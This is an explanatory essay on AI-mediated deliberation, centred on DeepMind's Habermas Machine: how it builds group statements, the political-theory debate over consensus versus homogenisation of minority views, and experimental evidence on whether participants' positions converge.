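# AI-Mediated Deliberation: Common Ground, Homogenisation and the Survival of Minority Views

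## How an AI mediator turns individual opinions into one group statement

In AI-mediated deliberation, a language model acts as the go-between in a group discussion. Each participant writes an opinion on a common question. The model turns those opinions into a group statement, a short text that the whole group might accept. The members vote on it, criticise it and vote again on a revised version. The method's developers propose it as an aid to citizens' assemblies, in which a small random sample of the public works through a contested issue. These assemblies are expensive and time-consuming, and they only work with small groups.

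The best-known system is the Habermas Machine. Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom and found that division within groups fell. What this result means depends partly on how the machine turns people's opinions into a joint statement, and partly on what "division" means.

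### The protocol

Tessler and colleagues sorted participants into groups of up to five and gave each group about an hour for three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or to privatise the National Health Service. Before any discussion, each participant rated a claim about each question on a seven-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. That rating is the participant's position. Each question then took the group about fifteen minutes, in this order:

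1. Each participant spends five minutes writing a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average was 65 words, and most people gave both a view and a justification.
2. The mediator turns the opinions into several candidate group statements.
3. Participants rate how strongly they endorse each candidate and, separately, how good its argument is. They also rank the candidates, and a ranked-choice election picks a winner.
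4. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner.
5. The mediator produces a new set of candidates from the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques.
6. Participants rate and rank the new set, and a second election picks a revised winner.
7. Participants choose between the initial and the revised winner, then answer a short survey on whether and how their views moved.

After the third question, all participants rated their positions again. Convergence here means that the distance between members' positions shrank from the first rating to the last. Participants knew throughout that an algorithm had written the statements.

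Participants in this procedure do not talk to each other. Professional mediators call this caucus mediation, in which the mediator meets each party privately and then proposes something that all of them might accept. Members of a Habermas Machine group also do not read each other's paragraphs, so they learn about the others' views only through the mediator's wording. In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the same team (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) counts it as an advantage that people can give their views anonymously and so feel less pressure to give the socially acceptable answer. They concede, however, that caucus mediation gives people little chance to build trust, empathy or a sense of reciprocity, which a group may need when it has to carry out what it agreed.

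### Inside the mediator

This example of the mechanism uses an invented group of five people and a real question from the study, whether to lower the voting age to 16.

| Member | Position (1 to 7) | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Amira | 7, strongly agree | People of 16 can work and pay tax |
| Bill | 6, agree | Voting early makes voting a habit |
| Chloe | 5, somewhat agree | The young live longest with the results |
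| Dev | 3, somewhat disagree | Schools teach too little about politics |
| Ellen | 2, disagree | The law treats 18 as the start of adulthood |

Three members lean towards the change and two against it, so Dev and Ellen hold the minority position.

The mediator consists of two language models and a voting rule. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, writes the candidate statements. It is a version of Chinchilla, which DeepMind described in 2022. The team fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrow task) on opinions and critiques from earlier sessions, paired with group statements that participants had rated as high-quality. The data covered 578 groups, 2,473 participants and 1,630 questions, though the 2026 essay gives 2,110 participants without explaining the difference. *Habermas Machine*, a LessWrong explainer that draws on the study's supplementary materials, adds that training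 ran in three rounds, each with fresh participants and roughly 5,000 samples, and that a statement needed an average quality score above 5 out of 7 to serve as an example to imitate. The training did not reward variety among the candidates. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues acknowledged that the system had no special mechanism for producing a representative spread of drafts, only a check against exact duplicates.

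The smaller model, with 1.4 billion parameters, is the reward model. It takes in the question, one member's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a single number for how much that member would like that candidate. The team trained it on real rankings. In the training sessions participants had ranked four candidates at a time, and the team broke each ranking into pairs (this statement over that one) and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning pairwise preferences into scores. If $r_i(a)$ is the score of statement $a$ for member $i$, the predicted probability that $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$ is

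$$P_i(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{r_i(a)}}{e^{r_i(a)} + e^{r_i(b)}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. A secondary training target used participants' quality ratings.

DeepMind calls this component a "personalised reward model", a name that has caused some confusion. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe a separate model for each participant, trained on rankings that the participant gave beforehand. The *Science* paper describes one model for everybody, personalised by feeding in each participant's own paragraph (and later their critique). The model therefore predicts Ellen's preferences from about sixty-five words of her writing, based on how people who wrote similar things ranked similar statements. Tessler and colleagues recognise that if these predictions are wrong for people from under-represented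 groups, or for people who struggle to put a view into words, the result will lean towards the preferences of those the model predicts well. A minority can therefore lose ground before anyone has voted.

The last step is a simulated election. The system converts each member's scores into a ranking of all the candidates, then combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons. Take three of the drafts for the invented group: a flat yes to votes at 16, a flat no, and a mixed text with a demand for better political teaching in schools and a note that members differ on the age. Suppose the reward model predicts that Amira and Bill will rank the flat yes first and the mixed text second, and that Dev and Ellen will rank the flat no first and the mixed text second. Chloe only somewhat favours the change, so her predicted ranking puts the mixed text first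 and the flat yes second. The mixed text wins because it beats the flat yes by three to two, with support from Chloe, Dev and Ellen, and the flat no by three to two, with support from Amira, Bill and Chloe. If Chloe had felt as strongly as Amira, the flat yes would have won by the same margin, which illustrates why some voting theorists call the Schulze method majoritarian.

Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Ellen may loathe a draft or find it only a little weaker than the one she ranks above it, and the simulated election treats the two cases alike. This was a deliberate choice. A predecessor of the Habermas Machine combined scores using social welfare functions, which ranged from one that weighted everyone's preferences equally to one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. Tessler and colleagues object that using such scores means assuming that one person's strength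 of feeling is comparable with another's, and that it rewards people who exaggerate.

In the published experiments, sixteen candidates entered the simulated election. The methods summary in *Science*, the LessWrong explainer and *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) all give this number. The 2026 essay gives 32, but only after an "e.g.", to illustrate how the method works in general.

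Voting also happens in two stages, which short descriptions tend to merge. According to Chooi and colleagues, the system samples sixteen statements, runs a simulated election and keeps only the winner, then repeats this until it has four winners. The human members rank those four in a real election under the same rule. Revel and Pénigaud instead describe members ranking the top four from one simulated election, but the *Science* paper describes repeating the whole procedure, which fits Chooi's version. The difference matters somewhat for minorities, because a runner-up with a different slant could survive into a top four, whereas four separate winners have each come first by the same test and so probably resemble each other more. In either version, members choose among four texts already filtered for predicted popularity, and by Chooi's account they see only those four out of 64 drafts.

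The generating model imitates statements that people rated highly, the reward model predicts how participants will rank candidate statements, and the aggregation rule turns those predicted rankings into one winner. Together they optimise wording for predicted endorsement, meaning participants' approval of the group statement. When the team removed components one at a time, the reward model and the voting rule accounted for most of the endorsement that statements won, so the election seems to matter most. No part of the training target concerns what happens to members' positions afterwards. The share of the text given to dissenting reasons counts only so far as it affects dissenters' predicted rankings.

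### How developers build such mediators now

Chinchilla was an early model, and the team gathered its data between January and August 2023. Today it is cheaper to give a general-purpose chatbot written instructions than to fine-tune a model. Tessler and colleagues note that the whole mediator could be built this way, with some loss in performance. In their comparison, the small reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger Google model that was given only instructions. According to the LessWrong explainer, the team got Gemini's rankings in two ways. They ranked candidate statements by how probable Gemini found the wording, given the person's opinion, and they also asked Gemini for a ranking directly. The explainer's author thought the probability method was strange and was not surprised that it failed. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now long out of date, so the comparison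 is better evidence that task-specific data helps than that current models are limited.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which an AI agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and then takes part in deliberations on the user's behalf. The agents write the opinions, rank every candidate statement in the pool, and can also write candidates themselves, a task the Habermas Machine left to one central model. The Schulze method again picks the winner, but the agents' predictions of how their users would vote are the only votes unless a user corrects them. The site's own agents run on Gemini 3 Flash with instructions and no special training.

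Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of turning opinions into a single statement, the simplest being one call to a language model that reads all the opinions and writes the text. Two other language models judged which of two statements better represented each agent's user, and scored how concretely a policymaker could act on each statement, from 1 to 5. The site's own method was the most representative, beating the one-call baseline in 62 per cent of clear verdicts under one judge and 93 per cent under the other, but it scored only 2.2 and 1.5 for concreteness. An instruction to be specific raised concreteness to 3.9 and 2.9. Low and colleagues suggest that a statement close to everybody has to stay near what everybody already shares, which pushes it towards generic language.

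That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. Two language models judged how representative the statements were. One rated the specific statements much less representative than the baseline, with a win rate of 26 per cent. The other gave them a win rate of 87 per cent, almost the same as that of the site's own method. The test covered ten deliberations, and no human participant rated the results.

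### Four things that can converge

People who say that a mediated group "converged" may mean any of four things. Wording converges when the drafts in front of a group grow more alike, or when different groups' statements do. Endorsement converges when members who disagreed about earlier drafts all approve of the same text. Positions converge when ratings on the seven-point scale move closer together. Reasons converge when people who held the same view for different reasons come to hold it for the same reasons.

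Suppose the mixed text wins the first vote in the group of five. Dev writes in his critique that it says too little about what schools fail to teach. Ellen writes that she can live with it. The revised winning statement reads roughly as follows: young people will live longest with today's decisions; schools should teach everyone how government works before they first vote; most members would lower the voting age to 16, and some would wait until that teaching is in place.

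All five endorse the statement. In the study, endorsing a statement meant personally agreeing with it, and Ellen can honestly say she does because she too wants better teaching and thinks the text describes the split fairly. The five then rate their positions again and give the same answers as before (7, 6, 5, 3 and 2). The group is still divided three to two, and the average gap between any two members is still 2.6 points.

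Ellen's position survived the process, but the statement omits her reason for it, which is that the law treats 18 as the start of adulthood. A reader would assume she is waiting for better civics lessons, which is Dev's view. Neither the endorsement ratings nor the position ratings would reveal the omission.

If Dev instead moves from 3 to 5, the group stands at four to one, the average gap falls to 2.2 points, and the experiment records convergence. Dev may have decided that proper teaching would answer his objection, and that it was his only one. Or he may have taken a fluent, balanced paragraph as the group's view and drifted towards it. His two ratings would be the same either way. The protocol collects a written justification from everyone before mediation, but afterwards only the survey on whether and how views moved, so reasons are the hardest of the four to trace.

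The LessWrong explainer reproduces a real session on compulsory voting, from a trial that mixed statements from the full system with statements from stripped-down versions. The full system's draft won the first vote. It mainly opposed fines for non-voters and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea that none of the five participants had brought up. The revised statements changed only minor details. Four of the five participants ended up against fines. The explainer lists the fifth as still dissenting, but notes that this person had stopped taking part by the critique phase. The participants might already have agreed on the turnout proposal without noticing, or they might equally have accepted it because the model put it in the draft.

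### Two readings of convergence

Tessler and colleagues see the mediator as helping people find common ground, meaning content that participants accept for their own reasons, including an agreed account of where they still disagree. They accept that someone may endorse a statement as a fair record of the discussion, a kind of "settled disagreement", without sharing all of it. On this reading, participants who change position do so on the merits, after meeting considerations they had not weighed before, in a setting without shouting or status. If this is right, the statements should include the minority's reasons as well as acknowledge that a minority exists. People who change position should be able to say what changed their minds, and some should move towards the minority whenever it has the better argument. The changes should outlast the session and depend little on which language model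 wrote the statements.

Critics see homogenisation, a loss of variety in positions or reasons caused by the process or the model rather than by the merits of what anyone said. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), examines the idea of democracy that the Habermas Machine's design assumes. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his argument as a claim that the optimisation target, the training data and the aggregation rule all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. An opinion piece in the Cypriot outlet Philenews, *Ένα γυαλόχαρτο για τη δημοκρατία* ("Sandpaper for democracy"), says more bluntly that minority voices have their corners forcibly rounded off for the sake of unanimity. On this account, a system that selects for endorsement favours text that nobody minds, and members who see only such text come to treat it as the group's view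 and move towards it. If so, statements would grow vaguer as groups grow larger or more divided, and Tessler and colleagues themselves warn of bland statements at scale. Unusual reasons would disappear from the text sooner than common ones. Positions would shift mostly towards the majority or towards whatever the model tends to write by default. In the latter case, separate groups using the same model would drift in the same direction without any contact.

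## What political theorists count as common ground

Political theorists debated how to tell reasoned agreement from mere drift in opinion long before anyone built an AI mediator, and some doubt that agreement is worth pursuing at all. The Habermas Machine's developers and critics both draw on this debate, sometimes loosely.

### What Habermas asks of a consensus

For Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. A unanimous show of hands proves little by itself. In *The Inclusion of the Other* (1996) he named conditions that a discussion has to meet before its result deserves trust: it shuts out nobody who has something relevant to contribute, everyone has an equal chance to speak, speakers mean what they say, and nobody is under any pressure except that of the better argument. The thinking behind this goes roughly as follows:

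1. A rule binds people legitimately only if there are reasons for it that they could accept.
2. Nobody can work out alone which reasons other people could accept, so the reasons have to face the objections of those concerned.
3. Surviving those objections means something only if pressure, exclusion or deceit did not produce the result.
4. An agreement therefore gets its authority from the process and the reasons behind it. The bare fact that everyone agreed is not enough.

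Real discussions never fully meet the conditions, so Habermas gave their outcomes only a presumption of rationality and held that citizens may reopen any of them. Revel and Pénigaud point out that in his theory, citizens discover problems and reasons through informal public debate, while parliaments and courts make and justify binding decisions. An AI mediator would fit a role in informal debate much more easily than one in making binding decisions.

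Habermas also distinguished consensus from compromise. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), a consensus rests on reasons that convince everyone in the same way, while the parties to a compromise may each accept it for different reasons. By that standard, much of what people call common ground is compromise. Suppose that in the invented group of five, Amira endorses the mixed statement because most of the group would lower the voting age, and Ellen endorses it because it promises better teaching. Habermas accepted fair compromises, but this agreement would not meet his definition of a rational consensus because their reasons differ.

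Palomo Hernández thinks the machine's name rests on a misreading. In Habermas's theory, people who argue in good faith have to be open to agreement, because otherwise they are only trying to impose a view. That does not make agreement the purpose of the discussion, and in a late article (2022) Habermas called consensus "unattainable". The developers' reading has some basis, but the critics' reading fits his later work better. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas described mutual understanding as the inherent goal of speech, and many readers before DeepMind took him for a theorist of consensus.

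Habermas himself sided with the critics. According to *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post relaying a report in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, he complained that the researchers had used his name for promotion and misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind answered that it did not intend to use the name for any future project. His objection means that the researchers cannot claim his authority for the machine, but it does not settle whether the machine is worthwhile.

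### The case against agreement as a goal

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, rejects the ideal of consensus through reasoning. *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) argues that reasoning cannot eliminate political conflict because political identities need a contrast between "us" and "them". Any settlement also draws a line between reasonable and unreasonable views, and power always influences where that line falls. Presenting the settlement as what reason requires hides the line, and people on the wrong side of it are outvoted and also lose their standing. Mouffe concludes that democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight hard but accept each other's right to fight, an approach she calls agonism. She also predicts that where mainstream politics offers no real choice, people will take their anger to movements that reject the democratic rules altogether.

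Even on Mouffe's account, adversaries need something in common. They share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what those words mean. She objects to consensus on their meaning, and above all to the habit of passing off one side's victory as everyone's view.

The American philosopher Nicholas Rescher reached a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. In *Pluralism: Against the Demand for Consensus* (1993) he argued that people reason from different experience and weigh the same considerations differently, so two people can disagree without either having made a mistake. If he is right, agreement doesn't guarantee truth. He also argued that a peaceful society can do without consensus if people acquiesce, meaning that they put up with decisions they think wrong because the alternative is worse. Ellen can live with votes at 16 and still believe that 18 is the right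 age. Moving her from a 2 to a 4 on the scale would not obviously benefit her.

Rescher's argument allows for persuasion. If people disagree partly because their experience differs, hearing about each other's experience could reasonably change some people's minds. But he opposes the demand that they reach agreement.

In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, Wichers applies this tradition to the Habermas Machine, drawing on Isaiah Berlin's view that some human values, such as liberty and equality or justice and mercy, conflict permanently. If he is right, better listening cannot produce harmony, and the merit of democracy is that people who lose a vote can try again later. Wichers argues that people whose view loses inside an algorithm have no such opportunity. She objects most to the choice of goal, because when a system is built to find agreement, its designers have decided that agreement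 is the point before anyone takes part. She calls the problem categorical, meaning that a better objective function would not fix it.

Tessler and colleagues reply that the machine's statements are proposals, which people can criticise, amend or reject. That partly restores the losers' standing, at least while someone keeps the process open. Wichers's claim that the problem is categorical also seems too strong. She recommends AI that maps the lines of conflict without choosing a side, but such a system would also have to optimise for something, such as the accuracy of the map. Her argument is therefore against one particular objective, which can be changed.

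### Agreement about what the disagreement is

John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer looked for a position between these camps in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They proposed that deliberation should aim for meta-consensus, agreement about what is in dispute without agreement on the answer. People can accept the other side's values as legitimate and its factual beliefs as credible, and they can agree on which options to choose from.

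In the voting-age group, Ellen would accept that giving young people a say is a legitimate aim, and Amira would accept that having a single legal age of adulthood is one too. Both would treat Bill's claim that early voting forms a habit as credible, whether or not they believed it. All five would agree that the choice is between 16, 17 and 18. If their ratings did not move, a study that measured only convergence would record a failure despite this agreement.

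Meta-consensus can also make voting work better. Imagine three voters:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| B | 17 | 18 | 16 |
| C | 18 | 16 | 17 |

Two of the three voters prefer 16 to 17, two prefer 17 to 18, and two prefer 18 to 16. Each age therefore loses to another by majority vote, and whoever decides the order of the votes can decide the winner. This cycle arises because C ranks 17 below both 16 and 18. Perhaps C wants voting to begin at a recognised legal milestone, and 17 is not one. If discussion convinces everyone that the real question is how early people should vote, C's ranking becomes 18, 17, 16. Then 17 beats both alternatives by two votes to one, although nobody has changed their first choice.

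In this example, the group escaped the circle because the question no longer included C's concern about legal milestones, which a follower of Mouffe would dislike. An agreed account of the dispute can exclude people just as an agreed answer can, and the minority most at risk is one that thinks the majority is asking the wrong question.

Tessler and colleagues also use the word "meta-consensus", but they mean that participants accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair, even if they disagree with its content. That is closer to Rescher's acquiescence. Elsewhere in their essay, the developers describe what Dryzek and Niemeyer had in mind, saying that a statement might take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y".

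### The critics of the Habermas Machine and its developers' replies

That formula is the developers' best answer to Palomo Hernández's main charge, that the machine depends on agreement in a way that deliberation does not. A discussion can be worthwhile even if the two sides find they are irreconcilable, because it improves the arguments and gives the eventual decision more legitimacy. He argues that the machine, however, has failed if it produces no agreement.

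Tessler and colleagues define common ground more loosely than he does, taking the term from linguistics, where it covers whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. A statement that sets out a disagreement can qualify, and can prepare the way for a vote or a negotiation. Revel and Pénigaud note that the generating model could be instructed to identify areas of disagreement. The machine can therefore record a settled disagreement. A narrower version of the objection remains, because the election always selects the top-ranked draft and gives members no way to reject them all. Low endorsement ratings would show that the winning draft was poor, but a frank account of the split wins only if members rank it first.

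The loose definition also creates a problem for the developers. If people can accept something for the sake of the conversation and keep their own beliefs, then finding common ground gives no reason to expect their positions to change. Any change in their positions needs a separate explanation.

Palomo Hernández also accuses the designers of a utilitarian idea of fairness, in which the best statement is the one with the highest average predicted agreement. That describes the machine's 2022 predecessor. The Habermas Machine combines rankings instead, and Tessler and colleagues point out that designers could adjust the aggregation rule to amplify minority voices. Palomo Hernández's deeper objection is that any aggregation rule takes what people want as given, whereas deliberation should help them work out what they ought to want. The critique round gives participants some chance to think again.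 Adjusting the rule would still protect minorities less than a safeguard they could invoke themselves, because the designers would decide whether to make the change.

Palomo Hernández's other main objection is that participants work alone and only write and judge drafts. He borrows the philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli's idea that automation copies the division of labour, in that it cuts a complex job into pieces and leaves people with the simplest ones. He concludes that when a participant changes position, the machine must have imposed the change, because participants don't exchange arguments as equals.

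That last step is too quick, because people change their minds when they read a newspaper or a chairman's summary, and a group statement could carry Dev's argument about schools to Amira in the same way. Revel and Pénigaud allow for this, using the political theorist Robert Goodin's phrase "deliberation within" for a person weighing reasons alone. They still find the machine's name unfortunate, because in Habermas's theory people change by giving reasons to one another, and adding statements together does not replace that. The exchange is possible, but it depends on whether Dev's argument gets into the group statement and in what form.

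Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, grants that AI can benefit deliberation but has doubts about an artificial generator of consensus. He questions the nature of the agreement it produces, its moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes, and connects all three to people's practical autonomy. These doubts apply to the goal of producing consensus, since the same language model could translate, summarise or put questions to participants without trying to bring them together. Tessler and colleagues likewise write that AI should support discussion and should not "collapse opinions into a forced perspective". But their machine selects drafts by predicted endorsement, so upholding this principle depends on people noticing when a draft has left them out.

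A third critic is the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra. In *Computation and Deliberation* (2024), a post for *Communications of the ACM*, he asks readers to imagine citizens in separate pods who make policy by talking only to the machine, and he denies that this is deliberation. He argues that people come to understand the values behind a disagreement through friction with one another, so a process that removes the friction removes that benefit. He also faults the *Science* study for not tracking how participants' attitudes to one another changed. Without that measurement, readers cannot tell whether participants came to respect their opponents or only reached a "linguistic compromise" that left the tension where it was. Participants may also have read the machine's statements less critically than human ones, because they tended to see them as less biased.

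The developers concede the weakness on trust and empathy, but they answer that how much this matters depends on the goal. Resolving a conflict may depend on trust, while agreeing on the text of a document may require less of it. They also ask readers to consider the people left out of face-to-face meetings, which is nearly everyone. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure, which partly supports the developers. But Sætra asked whether people came to respect their opponents, and a person can learn what opponents think without coming to respect them.

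Revel and Pénigaud attack an assumption that the other critics leave mostly alone, namely that a group has a collective will for a mediator to find. Their argument begins with a familiar result in voting theory. Take seven people and three statements:

| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

If the statement with the most first places wins, the group chooses *a*, with four. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, *b* wins by nine points to eight. The Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine uses, would choose *a*, because *a* beats each rival by four to three. Nobody ranks *b* last, but all three people in the minority rank *a* last. Each rule is defensible, and we can't tell from the seven rankings which rule reveals what the group "really" wants.

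Their other premises are that preferences depend on how someone asks for them (a secret ballot and a public one can give different results) and that theorists have never agreed on what a general will would be. They conclude that a mediator's statement is one of several reasonable pictures of the group, which can guide people but should not bind them. Treating it as the perfect expression of what people want is dangerous, because opponents would then appear to be resisting their own will. Revel and Pénigaud do not go as far as Mouffe. The Berkman Klein Center's *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) quotes them as saying that adversarial and unitary forms of democracy both exist, "each suited to different contexts". The developers largely accept the practical conclusion, since they say that the system should not produce binding policies on its own.

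### Which objections need an optimiser

Suppose a human mediator, with no computer, carries drafts between five people in separate rooms until all five accept the same one. Mouffe's objection applies fully to this mediator, as it does to any citizens' assembly that aims at a joint recommendation. The argument about the collective will also applies, because the mediator still has to choose between *a* and *b*. So does most of Sætra's complaint about missing contact, since the five people never meet, though it would not apply to an AI that moderated a live conversation. Palomo Hernández also complains about the agenda, because a language model proposed the questions and the designers removed those they thought likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments. But he accepts that setting the agenda is not really part of the machine, and any organiser who sets the questions has the same power.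 He says many of his criticisms extend to other organised forms of deliberation, although he thinks AI makes several of the problems worse.

Some objections apply to any machine mediator, even a chatbot that writes a plain summary without optimising it through a reward model or simulated election. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write without reflecting on norms or revising their own commitments. A human mediator, by contrast, can answer for her draft when someone challenges it. Sætra's worry about apparent neutrality also applies to any machine mediator, as does the political objection in Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, to the habit of handing democracy's problems to technology.

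One argument needs the optimiser:

1. The system chooses among drafts by how well it expects members to rank them.
2. A draft can do well because it states a real overlap. It can also do well because it is vague, because it omits whatever someone would object to, or because it is persuasive.
3. The selection step cannot tell these apart except through their effect on predicted rankings.
4. High endorsement is therefore weak evidence of common ground, and it gets weaker as the system searches through more drafts.

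A human mediator also has a motive to blur the text if her reputation depends on settlements. But she tries only a handful of drafts, while the machine screens dozens, and she can decide that an agreement is hollow and report that the parties still disagree. The weak point in the argument is the move to step 4. If people dislike vague statements and resent omissions, they will rank statements with these faults lower, and a well-trained reward model will learn to score them lower too. But a dissenter's ranking is only one of several, so this correction should work better for faults that annoy everyone than for faults that annoy a minority.

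### Four marks that would separate the two readings

Telling whether a given case of convergence is common ground or homogenisation requires observation. Four signs would help, though each has a weakness.

People who have found common ground can give reasons for their new position. This follows directly from Habermas's view that an agreement is only as good as the reasons behind it. If Dev moves from 3 to 5, he should be able to say what answered his objection, not only that the group seemed to be heading that way. But people are good at inventing reasons afterwards, and a fluent group statement gives them ready-made ones. A harder test would be to give Dev a new objection that the statement does not cover and see whether he can answer it.

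The change should also last. People who changed their position for a reason should still hold it after the group has gone home, when those who were following what they thought the group wanted no longer have that basis for it. Tessler and colleagues treat long-term acceptance of such agreements as an open question. A lasting change may still be a bad one, since people can stay persuaded by a poor argument for years. A reversal doesn't always count against the mediator either. Habermas expected people to revise their conclusions when they met a better argument, so a follow-up survey needs to ask why someone moved back.

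Another mark of common ground is that a different mediator would have led the group to similar positions. If the positions depend on who wrote the text, the writer probably supplied part of the result. Exact agreement is too much to ask, because two honestly run procedures can pick different winners from the same rankings, as the example of the seven voters shows. Tessler and colleagues add that common ground often involves a new synthesis that goes beyond the opinions people started with, and two good mediators could arrive at different ones. A fair test compares the positions and reasons people end up with, rather than the wording. The mediators also have to be substantially different. Two language models with similar training may share a slant, so a human mediator makes a better check.

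Finally, dissenters should recognise their view in the text. Revel and Pénigaud call a broader version of this the mirror criterion, which requires that citizens can recognise themselves in how others portray them. An endorsement rating does not measure this, as Ellen's missing reason showed. It would be better to ask her whether a stranger who had read only the statement could explain why she objects. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes that every draft carry a "tension" line naming the value conflicts still open, and that participants be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them, with extra challenges for under-represented groups. The software would also regenerate a clause without a given person's contribution, to check whether that contribution had made any difference. The paper reports no results from such a system, but its design would leave the judgement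 to dissenters, who are better placed than the majority to notice when a fair-sounding summary has lost their point.

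## Experiments on whether participants' positions converge

The main evidence for the claim that AI mediation brings people's positions closer together comes from three cohorts in the experiments that Tessler and colleagues ran in 2023. These cohorts included 1,692 of the study's 5,734 participants, in 349 groups, and completed 1,047 rounds of one question each. The team preregistered its sample sizes, exclusion rules and primary analyses, which left it less room to pick a flattering result afterwards.

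### The group agreement index

To measure division, Tessler and colleagues used a group agreement index: the share of members who agree with a claim minus the share who disagree, ignoring the sign. In symbols,

$$A = 100 \times \frac{|n_{\text{agree}} - n_{\text{disagree}}|}{n},$$

where $n$ counts everyone in the group, including anyone who is neutral. Agreement of any strength counts the same, so a 5 on the seven-point scale has the same effect as a 7.

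| Agree | Disagree | Neutral | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 60 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The invented voting-age group began with three members in favour and two against, which gives an index of 20. If Dev changes sides by moving from 3 to 5, the group is four to one in favour and the index rises 40 points to 60.

The index measures how many members are on each side, not how far apart they are, so it can miss a real narrowing of views. If the five ratings go from 7, 6, 5, 3 and 2 to 5, 5, 5, 3 and 3, the average gap between members falls from 2.6 points to 1.2, but the group is still split three to two and the index stays at 20. The index can also rise while people move apart. Starting from the same ratings, if Dev moves to 5, Bill and Chloe move to 7 and Ellen moves to 1, the index rises to 60 even though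 the average gap grows to 2.8.

The index doesn't record whether the majority is for or against, so it also doesn't show who persuaded whom. If a group starts at three to two in favour, its score rises from 20 to 60 whether one dissenter joins the majority or the minority wins over two people and the group ends at four to one against.

### Results in the three main cohorts

The index rose by 8.6 points in cohort 1, 9.3 in cohort 2 and 5.9 in cohort 3. The published standard errors imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly 5 to 12, 6 to 12 and 2 to 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the three increases. An average gain of about eight points is equivalent to one group in five moving from a three-two split to a four-one split, or a net change of side by one person in 25.

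The share of unanimous groups grew more visibly, from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in cohort 1, counting only rounds in which all five members answered before and after. The other two cohorts showed similar shifts. If every newly unanimous group had started at four to one, these groups alone would have added about 6.3 points to the average, most of the cohort's gain. Some probably started from a different split, but a good part of the convergence may still have come from lone dissenters joining the majority. This case matters most for minority positions, because a lone dissenter has no support within the group.

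The three cohorts also served to compare the full machine with versions that lacked some of its parts. In the compulsory-voting session from the LessWrong explainer *Habermas Machine*, for example, a version with no simulated election wrote the winning revised statement. The index therefore rose after mediation by several versions of a fine-tuned language model, and the rise does not show that selecting drafts for predicted endorsement caused people to shift their positions.

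### Reading other people's opinions without a mediator

People might converge simply because a group statement shows them what others think. To test this, Tessler and colleagues recruited another 372 people in 75 groups, who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements and then rated their own positions again. Their agreement did not change (b = −0.005, or minus half a point, with an interval of about −2.5 to 1.5). A direct comparison with the mediated cohorts found a significant difference (P = 0.006). This comparison matters because a clear result in one sample and a null result in another do not by themselves show that the two samples differ.

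Like participants in the main cohorts, those in the opinion-exposure control thought about the question, put their view into words and gave a position twice, so none of these steps alone can produce the gain. The control also helps to test for random error. If one member of a three-two group switches sides by mistake the second time, the index stays at 20 if that person was in the majority and rises to 60 if they were in the minority. Such errors therefore raise the scores of closely split groups, and they lower the scores of unanimous ones. The opinion-exposure groups showed no overall gain, so these errors probably did not create the gain in the main cohorts.

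The control is less useful for showing which part of the mediation made the difference. Mediated participants read a polished text, knew that it was supposed to speak for their group, voted on it, criticised it and saw a revision. People in the control did none of this. The synthesis of arguments may have made the difference, as the common-ground reading suggests. The homogenisation reading points instead to the label, which may have mattered because a text presented as the group's statement gives people a norm to follow, unlike four separate paragraphs. The team also recruited the control as a separate cohort, so differences between the samples may have contributed.

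According to the summary in *Science*, convergence did not occur when discussants "directly exchanged views". That phrase overstates what happened in the control condition, where participants read and rated paragraphs but could not ask questions or answer objections. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), an experiment on whether reflecting with an AI beforehand improves discussion, had a fuller baseline. Participants in every condition joined a live, anonymous group discussion, including those who had no AI and no structured reflection. The Habermas Machine study had no live discussion condition, so it cannot show that the machine does better than conversation.

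### Human mediators in the same role

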